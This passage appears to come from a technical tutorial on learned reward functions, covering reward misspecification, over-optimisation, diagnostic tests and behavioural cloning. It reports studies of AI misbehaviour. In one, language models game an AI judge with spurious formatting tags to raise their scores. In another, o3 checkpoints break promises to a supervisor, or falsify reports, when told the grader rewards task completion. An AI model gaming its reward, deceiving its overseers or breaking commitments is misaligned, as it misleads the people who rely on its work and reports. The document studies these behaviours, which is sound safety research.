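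The third problem occurs when the reward model can't observe something the preferences depend on. When the feeding robot's learned reward had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the learned reward had that information. A reward model may need information that the policy doesn't. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

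A network may fail even when its inputs contain all the information it needs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received every measurement needed to work this out but never learned to combine them. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. This supports using a short hand-designed feature when a person can name what matters.

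In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid tasks around traps of this kind. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good trajectories end with the agent standing at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a learned reward function may reward the agent for standing still anywhere. In the version with lava, an ordinary preference learner scored an average of 8.7, with enormous variation between training runs, because some learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward calm water. Choosing informative trajectories and ranking them in full raised the average to 17.7. Across the six tasks, though, the statistical evidence for this remedy is weak, and no method did well on the task that involved finding a door.

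### Adding a reason to each label

A label shows which trajectory is better but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason, as a short phrase such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the phrase to determine which part of a trajectory's score may explain the label.

A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable encoder turns the trajectory into a vector φ, and the learned reward is φ · θ. The method splits φ in two:

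part along the reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ
remainder = φ − part along the reason

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, size and redness. (Entries in a real embedding have no such labels.) Let the reason be (1, 0), along size, and the task vector be (1, 1). In every training pair, the robot picks up a large red cube in one clip, with φ = (2, 3), and a small blue one in the other, with φ = (1, 0). The rewards are 5 and 1, so the prediction is right, but three of the four points between them come from colour. With the colours swapped, the large blue cube has φ = (2, 0) and scores 2, while the small red cube has φ = (1, 3) and scores 4, so the prediction is wrong.

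ReCouPLe adds two requirements. The parts along the reason must predict the label on their own, which they do here because 2 is more than 1. The remainders must also give both clips the same reward. Here they give 3 and 0, so the loss includes the squared gap of 9. Training reduces this penalty by changing the encoder until redness no longer affects the score. After the swap, the large blue cube correctly scores 2 and the small red one 1. A looser version of the method requires only that the gap along the reason be larger than the gap in the remainder, which suits data where people give many different reasons.

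Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: picking up, pushing, placing and pulling the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. For the test, they swapped the colours. The table shows how often each model picked the right trajectory from camera images after the swap. With the original colours, nearly every figure was above 83%, and most were close to 100%.

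| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model, trained on one task | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary preference model, trained on all four | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reason as an extra training target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model with 5.3% had learned the colour almost perfectly. Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, probably because no single colour was right in all of them. ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller when the models received measurements of the cubes instead of images. With these measurements, it scored 86.0% on pulling, slightly below the 90.7% of the ordinary model trained on all four tasks.

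Adding labels improved accuracy less than adding reasons. In a two-task version, going from 200 to 2,000 labels per task raised the ordinary model's accuracy on picking from 57% to 69%, and ReCouPLe's from 73% to 91%. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the 1,000 labels per task came with a reason, so annotators may not need to explain every choice. On a task it had never trained on, ReCouPLe's accuracy was still low at 66%, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

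A program wrote all of these reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. Real people may leave out the real reason for their choice or give one that sounds better. An annotator who gives a reason also names a feature without specifying how its value changes from state to state. If an annotator had said "the spoon is closer to the mouth", the feeding robot's network might still have learned to push the spoon forward, because in its data moving forward always brought the spoon closer.

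### How low does the error have to be?

Raising accuracy from 97% to 99.9% might still not be enough, depending on the data distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned reward's expected error on the data is low enough, the policy that maximises it has low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there is a data distribution on which a learned reward can have an error that low and still lead to high regret.

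The order of the choices resolves the apparent conflict. Suppose the test data for the cup problem contains the four routes equally often, and error is the average gap between learned and true reward. Route A is truly worth −5 and the best routes, B and D, are worth −3. For the robot to choose A, the learned reward must overrate A by at least 2 points, underrate both B and D by at least 2, or combine the two. Overrating A alone gives the smallest average error, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing C would require a larger error. So with any learned reward whose average error is below 0.5, the robot takes B or D and has no regret. This is the first result, and it requires data that covers every route.

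An error bound can also be set before anyone knows how often each route appears in the test data. Say the average error must be at most 0.01, and route A turns out to appear on one trip in a thousand. Overrating A by slightly more than 2 points adds only about 0.002 to the average, so the error stays within the bound even though the robot spills the coffee every time. A bound of 0.0001 would allow the same failure if A appeared on one trip in 100,000.

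This problem is hard to avoid in large environments. If a building has 10,000 bad routes, at least one of them makes up no more than one in 10,000 trips in any dataset we collect. Reinforcement learning can produce the wrong behaviour if it finds just one bad route that the learned reward overrates.

### A rare mistake under a penalty

Fluri and colleagues show that a preference model with low test error can still produce a policy with high regret, even when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This penalty is meant to keep a language model near behaviour that the data covers.

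Suppose the reference policy produces one bad behaviour with probability 0.001. This behaviour has a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. For every other behaviour, both rewards are 0.5. The expected error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and a test with 1,000 pairs of samples would include the bad behaviour only about twice.

As in the derivation of direct preference optimisation, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward / λ) and rescales, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an exponential tilting of the reference policy. With λ = 0.1, the bad behaviour gets a weight of

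0.001 × exp(10) = 22.0

and everything else together gets

0.999 × exp(5) = 148.3

so the policy chooses the bad behaviour with probability 22.0 / (22.0 + 148.3), or 13%. The same sum with other penalties gives this table:

| Penalty λ | Chance of the bad behaviour | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
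| 0.1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the policy from mostly harmless to almost always wrong, while the learned reward rises nearly to its maximum.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this kind of damage. The gap between a policy's learned and true value is at most the root-mean-square error on the training data times a coverage factor, which grows as the policy moves away from that data. The example comes close to this limit. Its root-mean-square error is √0.001, or 0.032. With λ = 0.1, the coverage factor is 4.2, so the limit is 0.132, and the actual gap is 0.129. With λ = 0.05, the factor is 30, and the limit and the actual gap are both 0.96.

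### What a penalty costs

A penalty of 0.2 would nearly solve the problem in the table. But it would limit the rare behaviour to 1.2% even if the learned reward were correct and that behaviour were excellent, just as a reference policy that favoured route A kept the robot off route B on most trips.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also objects that, with a penalty, the policy still maximises the same wrong reward within a smaller region. It argues for correcting the reward itself, and notes that some recent large training runs on reasoning tasks have worked without any penalty.

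Those tasks tend to have answers that a program can check. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much this matters. They trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. In some runs the reward came from a program that checked the answer and its format, and in others from another small language model acting as a judge, which had access to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

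| Training | Program, smaller model | Program, larger model | Judge, smaller model | Judge, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for leaving the reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when used with the reliable program, but it kept the larger model from collapsing when used with the judge. Without the penalty, the models trained with the judge learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. These caused scoring errors, and the judge's scores kept rising as accuracy fell.

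The last row is the alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose. Gradient regularisation discourages training from settling on parameters where a small change would change the reward a lot. They reason that exploits tend to be this sensitive, because a wrong answer with the right odd formatting scores far higher than the same answer without it, while the reward for genuine quality should change more gradually. The method also beat the penalty when the reward was a preference model. A judge preferred a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers 20.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.7% after training with no penalty, 27.6% with the penalty and 29.2% with gradient regularisation.

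The formal argument for the method assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour rewards that are flat but wrong. It might do little for the feeding robot, because the robot's learned reward rose steadily as the spoon moved forward, with no narrow peak to avoid.

They also tested resetting the reference to the current policy at intervals. On a summarisation task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but left another's almost unchanged, at 82.0% against 82.5%. In theory, two rounds with λ = 0.1 lead to the same ideal policy as one round with λ = 0.05. In the example above, that reduction in λ would raise the chance of the bad behaviour from 13% to 96%. The benefit must therefore come from the path training takes, which is harder to rely on.

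The evidence that a penalty helps is weaker in robotics. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data, and subtracted the estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, and the results got worse, apparently because the policy could also exploit errors in the classifier. A language model doesn't need such a classifier, because the reference policy directly gives the probability of any answer.

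### Stopping before the policy gets worse

More training on a flawed reward often helps at first. Take the careful rater from an earlier section, who thinks a spill is only as bad as 1.5 minutes. A reward learned from this rater gives route A −2.5, B and D −3 each, and C −6. If the reference policy takes all four routes equally often, weakening the penalty has the following effect:

| Penalty λ | Takes A | Takes B or D | Takes C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
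|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 50% | 25% | −3.6 | −4.25 |
| 1 | 45% | 54% | 1% | −2.8 | −3.9 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 21% | 0% | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −2.5 | −5 |

At first, most of the gain in learned reward comes from giving up the six-minute route, which the rater and the expert both dislike. Once that route is gone, the policy can raise the learned reward further only by moving trips from B and D to A, and every such move lowers the true reward. This is *over-optimisation*, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

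Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in many small artificial environments. They trained policies on rewards that mixed the true reward with a random one, at increasing strengths of optimisation. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, so an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline.

Their geometric explanation fits the cup problem. The average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so training moves these frequencies in a straight line towards more learned reward until it reaches a limit, such as a route whose frequency can't fall below zero. Training then has to change direction, and it may start to lower the true reward while still raising the learned one, even if both were rising before.

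Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training that provably avoids the decline. It is hard to know when to stop because only the learned reward is available during training, and it rises all the way down the table. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how far the two rewards can differ, and a cautious assumption stops training early even when the learned reward was right. In the cup problem, a robot that stops at λ = 1 averages −3.9, which is better than −5 but still well short of the expert's −3.

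### New labels for new behaviour

Fresh labels can correct the preference model's error itself. In the example with the rare mistake, a policy trained with λ = 0.05 shows the bad behaviour 96% of the time, so a person who compares a few of its outputs with other behaviour will quickly find it, even though the old data almost never showed it. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels throughout training for this reason.

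Labelling the policy's mistakes takes annotators' time, and the policy has to make those mistakes first, which matters if it controls a real robot. Correcting one behaviour that the reward model overrates may also lead the policy to exploit another, and an environment can have thousands of them. The labels work only if people can recognise the problem and the reward model has the inputs to represent it.

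Tien and colleagues found that fresh labels don't always work, even in simulation. They started with a policy trained on a misleading reward. Then, 50 times over, they sampled 10 new trajectories, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This test was preliminary, and it added fresh labels only after the policy had been trained on the misleading reward, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected labels from early in training.

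A cheaper option is to reweight the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the policy produces the bad behaviour 129 times as often as the reference policy did, so the few labels that involve it would get far more weight. Reweighting can't help if the old data never included the behaviour, and when a few labels are weighted heavily, the result depends a lot on which examples happened to be labelled.

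### Aiming for the grader's approval

In all these cases the learned reward contained an error. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training. If a grader always rewards what the developers want, a policy that aims for the developers' goal and one that aims for the grader's approval will behave the same way. They will behave differently only when the grader would reward something other than what the developers want.

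Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them in language models. They tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said the opposite. Neither set described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

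Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a choice between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

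The researchers also ran the experiment with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence increased on average during training. The gaps changed much less when the documents instead set users, leadership and a fictional European law against each other. So the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

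Another test used two models that other researchers had trained in a setting where cheating on coding tests earned reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early version's rate of broken promises. The gap between two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Much of the reward in this kind of training comes from automatic checks instead of a preference model, so the results apply to preference-based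 training only by analogy.

Approval is still closely analogous to the colour red in the cube example. It accompanies good behaviour in training but doesn't make the behaviour good, just as being red didn't make the larger cube larger. Researchers could separate colour from size by collecting data in which the larger cube was blue. Separating approval from good behaviour is much harder, because a grader also scores any new training example, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward again gets a perfect score.

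## Testing whether the policy behaves like the expert

A policy can fail to behave like the expert for two quite different reasons. The learned reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or the reward may be sound and training may have failed to find the behaviour it favours. These faults need different repairs, so it helps to test in an order that separates them:

1. Check the preference model on held-out comparisons, including some that show the trained policy's own trajectories.
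2. Score the expert's demonstrations and the policy's trajectories with the learned reward.
3. Freeze the learned reward and train new policies on it from scratch.
4. Compare the policy's state visits, features and actions with the expert's.
5. Change the environment so that cues which used to go together come apart.
6. Ask the expert to judge pairs without knowing who produced which trajectory.

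### Held-out comparisons

Held-out accuracy can show that a preference model hasn't learned its labels, but not that it is wrong about behaviour missing from the held-out pairs. This is how Tien and colleagues' robot arms could fail even though their preference models had accuracies above 92%. The remedy is to label new pairs that include the trained policy's trajectories. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the same point about language models. During training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other answers may be misleading.

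It also helps to split the result by type of failure. In the simulated version of the drawer task in *CriticHack*, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Only about one failure in six was of this kind. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and there the figure works out at about 91%, so the average looked good:

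0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

With a different starting policy and the trained policies' attempts included, the overall figure was 81%, but it was 37% for wrong drawers, meaning the reward model usually scored opening the wrong drawer above opening the right one.

When a task has no programmed reward, people have to supply the correct answers for the test. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared how three robot reward models and human evaluators ranked real robot attempts. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs the same way as the evaluators for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

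### Scores for the expert and for the policy

The next test is to score the expert's and the policy's trajectories with the learned reward, much as Tien and colleagues did with their two policies. If the policy's trajectories score higher but the expert rejects them, the reward is wrong. If the expert likes them, the policy may have outdone the expert. If they score lower, the policy was probably trained poorly, though the reward may also have faults.

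The careful rater counts a spill as 1.5 minutes. The reward from this rater gives the robot's route A a higher score than the expert's route B. The expert rejects A, so more training on this reward can't make the robot behave like the expert.

*CriticHack* describes a version of this test that can be run before any training. It sorts the starting policy's attempts by outcome, then compares each outcome's average score with the scores of the attempts it could replace. Outcomes that score higher than those attempts become more common during training. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer scored far above the usual failures. Training on the learned reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, while training on the simulator's record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6.

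The paper also tested the rule on a robot that had to stack one particular cube. The starting policy chose cubes by position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one. The rule identified one of three layouts as dangerous. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout but not in the other two. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies that tested it. However, it can't predict a failure that the starting policy never produces, or one that nobody thought to count separately.

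### New policies on a frozen reward

In the usual training loop, the reward and the policy are trained together. The reward may guide the policy well at each stage without ever being accurate for all behaviour at once. A new policy starts out behaving badly, so its training depends on parts of the reward that the old policy no longer uses.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on the simulated running cheetah. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards from 2,000 synthetic comparisons each, froze them, and trained five new policies on each reward. When the original policies trained for longer, they improved, but the new policies got worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that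 with 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running and so gave little information about how to get from bad running to good. They found no such decline in a small grid world.

In another grid world, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data barely covered the other one, and some reward networks gave high scores to squares in the room the data barely covered. New policies trained on a single network often did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, although averaging had made little difference to the original policies.

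A reward inferred from demonstrations can also work for the policy trained alongside it but fail for new policies. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained a policy in a maze alongside such a reward. That policy earned −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −30.7. *EvIL* (2024) found similar failures in simulated walking, and reduced them by averaging several rewards and restarting the policy during reward learning.

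More recent results are mixed. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards came close to optimal in traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic planning. But the insulin policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which froze a reward model that didn't come from preferences, the policy badly exploited the model's errors in only one training run. The test should therefore include several policies trained from different random seeds, some of them for longer than usual.

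The original policy can still be good if relearning fails. McKinney and colleagues note that anyone who needs a policy only for the training environment can keep it and discard the reward. Conversely, a wrong reward can pass the test if it favours the right behaviour in the training environment. If all the new policies fail, the learning algorithm may be at fault, so this case again requires the scores from step 2.

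### Visits, features and actions

The next step is to record many trips by the expert and the policy from the same starting points. Comparing the share of time each spends in each state shows whether they go to the same places, and comparing their average features shows whether they achieve the same results. To compare actions, one can give the policy the states from the expert's recordings and count how often it chooses the same action as the expert.

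The standard for a match determines which differences between the policy and the expert count as failures. For example, taking route D is a failure only if the task requires the expert's own route.

A policy can match the expert's average and still behave differently. The robot that takes A on 60% of trips and C on the rest averages three minutes, like the expert, but none of its trips lasts three minutes. Comparing the distribution of trip times would reveal the difference even if nobody recorded the spills. Counting unwanted events separately from task failures also helps. *CriticHack* counted a wrong-drawer failure only when the robot failed to open the right drawer, so opening both drawers counted as an ordinary success. Counting every time the robot opened the wrong drawer raised the measured increase from 10.9 points to 15.7.

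These comparisons miss any differences in behavior that the features don't capture. Matching the expert's recorded actions also doesn't show what the policy does in states the expert never reached.

### Cues that come apart

We can find out whether a policy relies on the wrong cue by changing one thing at a time. In the cup problem, we could close routes B and D. The expert would then take A (−5) rather than C (−6). A robot that counts a spill as 1,000 minutes would take C, although it had matched the expert perfectly until then. The robot that counts a spill as 1.5 minutes would take A, like the expert, so this change detects a spill penalty that is too high but not one that is too low.

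A learned reward may still be right when the old policy fails in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, and policies trained in the original maze ran straight into it. The researchers then trained new policies in the changed maze. Policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons in the original maze averaged −5.0, while those trained on the true reward averaged −6.6, so the learned reward had carried over.

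Editing the recording of an attempt is sometimes enough to test what the reward gives credit for. *CriticHack* redrew the images of each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, then scored the attempt again. If the score falls, the original score included credit for moving those objects. Training on the redrawn images raised successes in the simulated drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

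This test can only separate cues that somebody suspects, so the people who design the changes should search the training data for anything that nearly always accompanies success.

### Blind pairs

Finally, the expert can compare pairs of trajectories from the same starting point, one by the policy and one by the expert, shown in random order and without labels. Asking which is better tests for a value match, while asking which one the expert made tests for something closer to a trajectory match.

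RoboArena, which supplied the human judgements that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy used, runs a similar test but compares only policies. An evaluator chooses a task, and randomly selected policies, whose identities are hidden, attempt it on the same robot from similar starting conditions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, picks the better of a representative pair, and writes a short reason.

If the expert has no preference and must choose, the policy should win 50 of 100 pairs, give or take 10. But a policy that is clearly better on half the trips and clearly worse on the other half would get the same result, so the expert should be able to call a pair equal and should give reasons. Blind pairs also miss rare failures. If the robot drops the cup on one trip in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 pairs will include a drop.

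### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training policies takes time, and a poor result may be the training algorithm's fault. Several measures therefore compare rewards directly. The best known is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It first removes *potential shaping*, which means bonuses for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it. These change the reward for each step but not which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps:

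distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of a policy trained on the learned reward, even in a new environment, provided the chosen steps include those the best policies take.

They also built a reward called Mirage to show what happens without that coverage. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from random behaviour and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, but 0.397 on steps from a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot. Policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

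*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness. Removing the shaping requires scores for steps outside the learned reward's training data, where those scores may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) defines a more general family of such distances. All of them need the true reward to measure a learned reward's error, so outside a benchmark they can only show how far two learned rewards differ.

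### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced the true reward with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, measures how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

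The careful rater's reward ranks A first, then B and D, then C, whereas the expert ranks B and D first, then A, then C.

| Pair | Expert prefers | Learned reward prefers | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | Q |
| A and D | D | A | Q |
| A and C | A | A | P |
| B and C | B | B | P |
| D and C | D | D | P |
| B and D | Neither | Neither | Nothing |

So P is 3, Q is 2, and TAC is (3 − 2) / √(5 × 5) = 0.2.

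A reward that counts a spill as three minutes orders every pair correctly, so its TAC is 1, but this same reward led the policy to spill the coffee in the second building. TAC can detect this error if the ranking includes gambles as well as single trips, which the definition allows. One such gamble is the unreliable lift, which turns out like B or C with equal chance. The expert ranks it above A, but it scores lower than A under the learned reward. With the lift included, P is 8 and Q is 1, so TAC falls to 7/9, or 0.78.

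The choice of trajectories therefore matters a lot. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether TAC helps people design a reward. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had chosen the better clip in 148 pairs, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. After every change, all participants saw the total reward of each clip, and six of them also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained five agents on each final reward and tested them on 125 landings in all.

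The average success rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants also reported about 30% less mental workload with TAC. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without it.

The same study turned TAC into a training loss by replacing the count of correct pairs with a smooth version:

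average of y × tanh(α × (reward of 1 − reward of 2))

where y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference. Because tanh levels off, a label that contradicts the model strongly has little influence, whereas in the usual cross-entropy loss it keeps pulling. On the landing task, the new loss gave 70% success against 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it gave clearly faster laps, averaging 270.7 seconds against 277.7.

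### When no true reward exists

TAC needs only a person's ranking, but it gives every pair equal weight, and reinforcement learning doesn't. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) scores rewards by TAC over 500 trajectories and argues that this tests the whole ranking, while a trained policy tests only the top of it. But training pushes the policy toward the top of the ranking, so errors there matter most. If a reward ranked 499 trajectories perfectly but put the worst one first, only 499 of 124,750 pairs would be wrong. TAC would be 0.992, and training on that reward would push the policy toward the worst trajectory.

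Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to derive a finer measure from the same comparisons. They copy the policy that produced the rejected trajectories, then move it step by step towards the policy that produced the preferred ones. This should give a series of policies of increasing quality, which a good reward should rank in the same order. In a task with a key and a door, they altered the true reward by adding a large bonus for an unrelated goal. TAC still gave the altered reward a perfect 1, while their measure gave it 0.48 and the true reward 0.98.

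The comparison puts TAC at a disadvantage because every pair contained an expert's trajectory and a mediocre one. A more varied set might have revealed the bonus. The new measure also assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert, which is often false when people choose the better of two poor attempts. Wang and colleagues add that a high score supports the reward only for behaviour that the trajectories cover.

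### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a coffee robot learned its reward from hired labellers in the first building. The readings below are invented. To keep the numbers simple, the example assumes that the expert never makes a mistake when comparing trips.

| Test | Invented reading | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 97% correct on old pairs, 34% on new pairs that include one of the policy's trips | The reward is unreliable where the policy now goes |
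| Scores | Expert −3.00, policy −2.55, and the expert rejects most of the policy's trips | The reward favours the wrong trips, so more training won't help |
| New policies | Five out of five take A on about 90% of trips | The result isn't an accident of one training run |
| Features | Expert: 3.0 minutes, no spills. Policy: 1.2 minutes, 0.9 spills | The policy accepts spills to save time |
| Altered recordings | Removing a spill adds 1.5 points, and removing a minute adds 1 | The reward detects spills but penalises them too little |
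| Blind pairs | The expert prefers their own trip in 90 of 100 pairs and calls 10 equal | The policy falls short in value, not just in its choice of route |

Removing a spill raised the predicted reward, so the reward model needs better data. If it hadn't, the model would probably have needed a new input, such as a sensor under the cup. The next step is to find out whose judgement to collect by asking the original labellers to compare one-minute trips with spills to three-minute trips without them. If they prefer the trips with spills, more of their labels would strengthen the error, so the expert has to do the labelling.

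Suppose instead that they choose the dry trip in 48 of 50 pairs. They share the expert's priorities on this point, so the old data probably contained too few pairs of this kind. The researchers should add the new labels, continue training the reward and the policy together, and repeat the tests from the first one, using the new policy's trips. If the robot will also work in the second building, the new pairs should include dry trips of four and a half minutes, because a spill penalty of 2.5 minutes would correct the robot's route in the first building but not in the second.

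## Training directly on expert demonstrations

When a learned reward fails the tests in the previous section, one option is to drop the reward and train the policy to copy the expert. The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning. It turns the demonstrations into a list of states, each paired with the action the expert took there, and trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. The usual objective is the log loss:

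loss = sum over all recorded steps of log(1 / π(expert's action | state))

where π(expert's action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A step adds nothing to the loss if this probability is 1, 0.11 if it is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Suppose the expert turns towards route B on 70% of trips and towards D on the rest. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy gives the two turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Cloning therefore trains the policy to match the expert's trajectories, including the expert's habit of favouring one side of the building.

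Cloning can work well on a single narrow task with a modest amount of data. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) describes a cheap robot arm that had to pick up an object among distractors and put it down. One cloned policy succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100.

### How one mistake leads to others

A cloned policy learns only from states that the expert reached. If a robot drifts towards a wall that the expert never came near, the policy has no example of how to steer away, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

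Suppose the policy has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake at each step of a 100-step trip. About 90% of trips (0.999 to the power 100) then contain no mistake. The loss on the other 10% depends on whether the policy recovers. If each wrong step loses 1 point and the policy always recovers at once, the average loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points per trip. If it never recovers, every later step is also wrong, and the average loss is about 4.9 points.

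Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a policy loses on average at most T²ε more points than the expert, where T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's average error rate in the states the expert visits. This is because the policy's chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can lose it at most T points. In this example, with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 points. A policy reaches this limit if it goes wrong at the first step on 10% of trips, losing all 100 points each time, and makes no mistakes on the other trips. Its average error rate is still 0.001. If the trip were twice as long, the limit would be 40 points.

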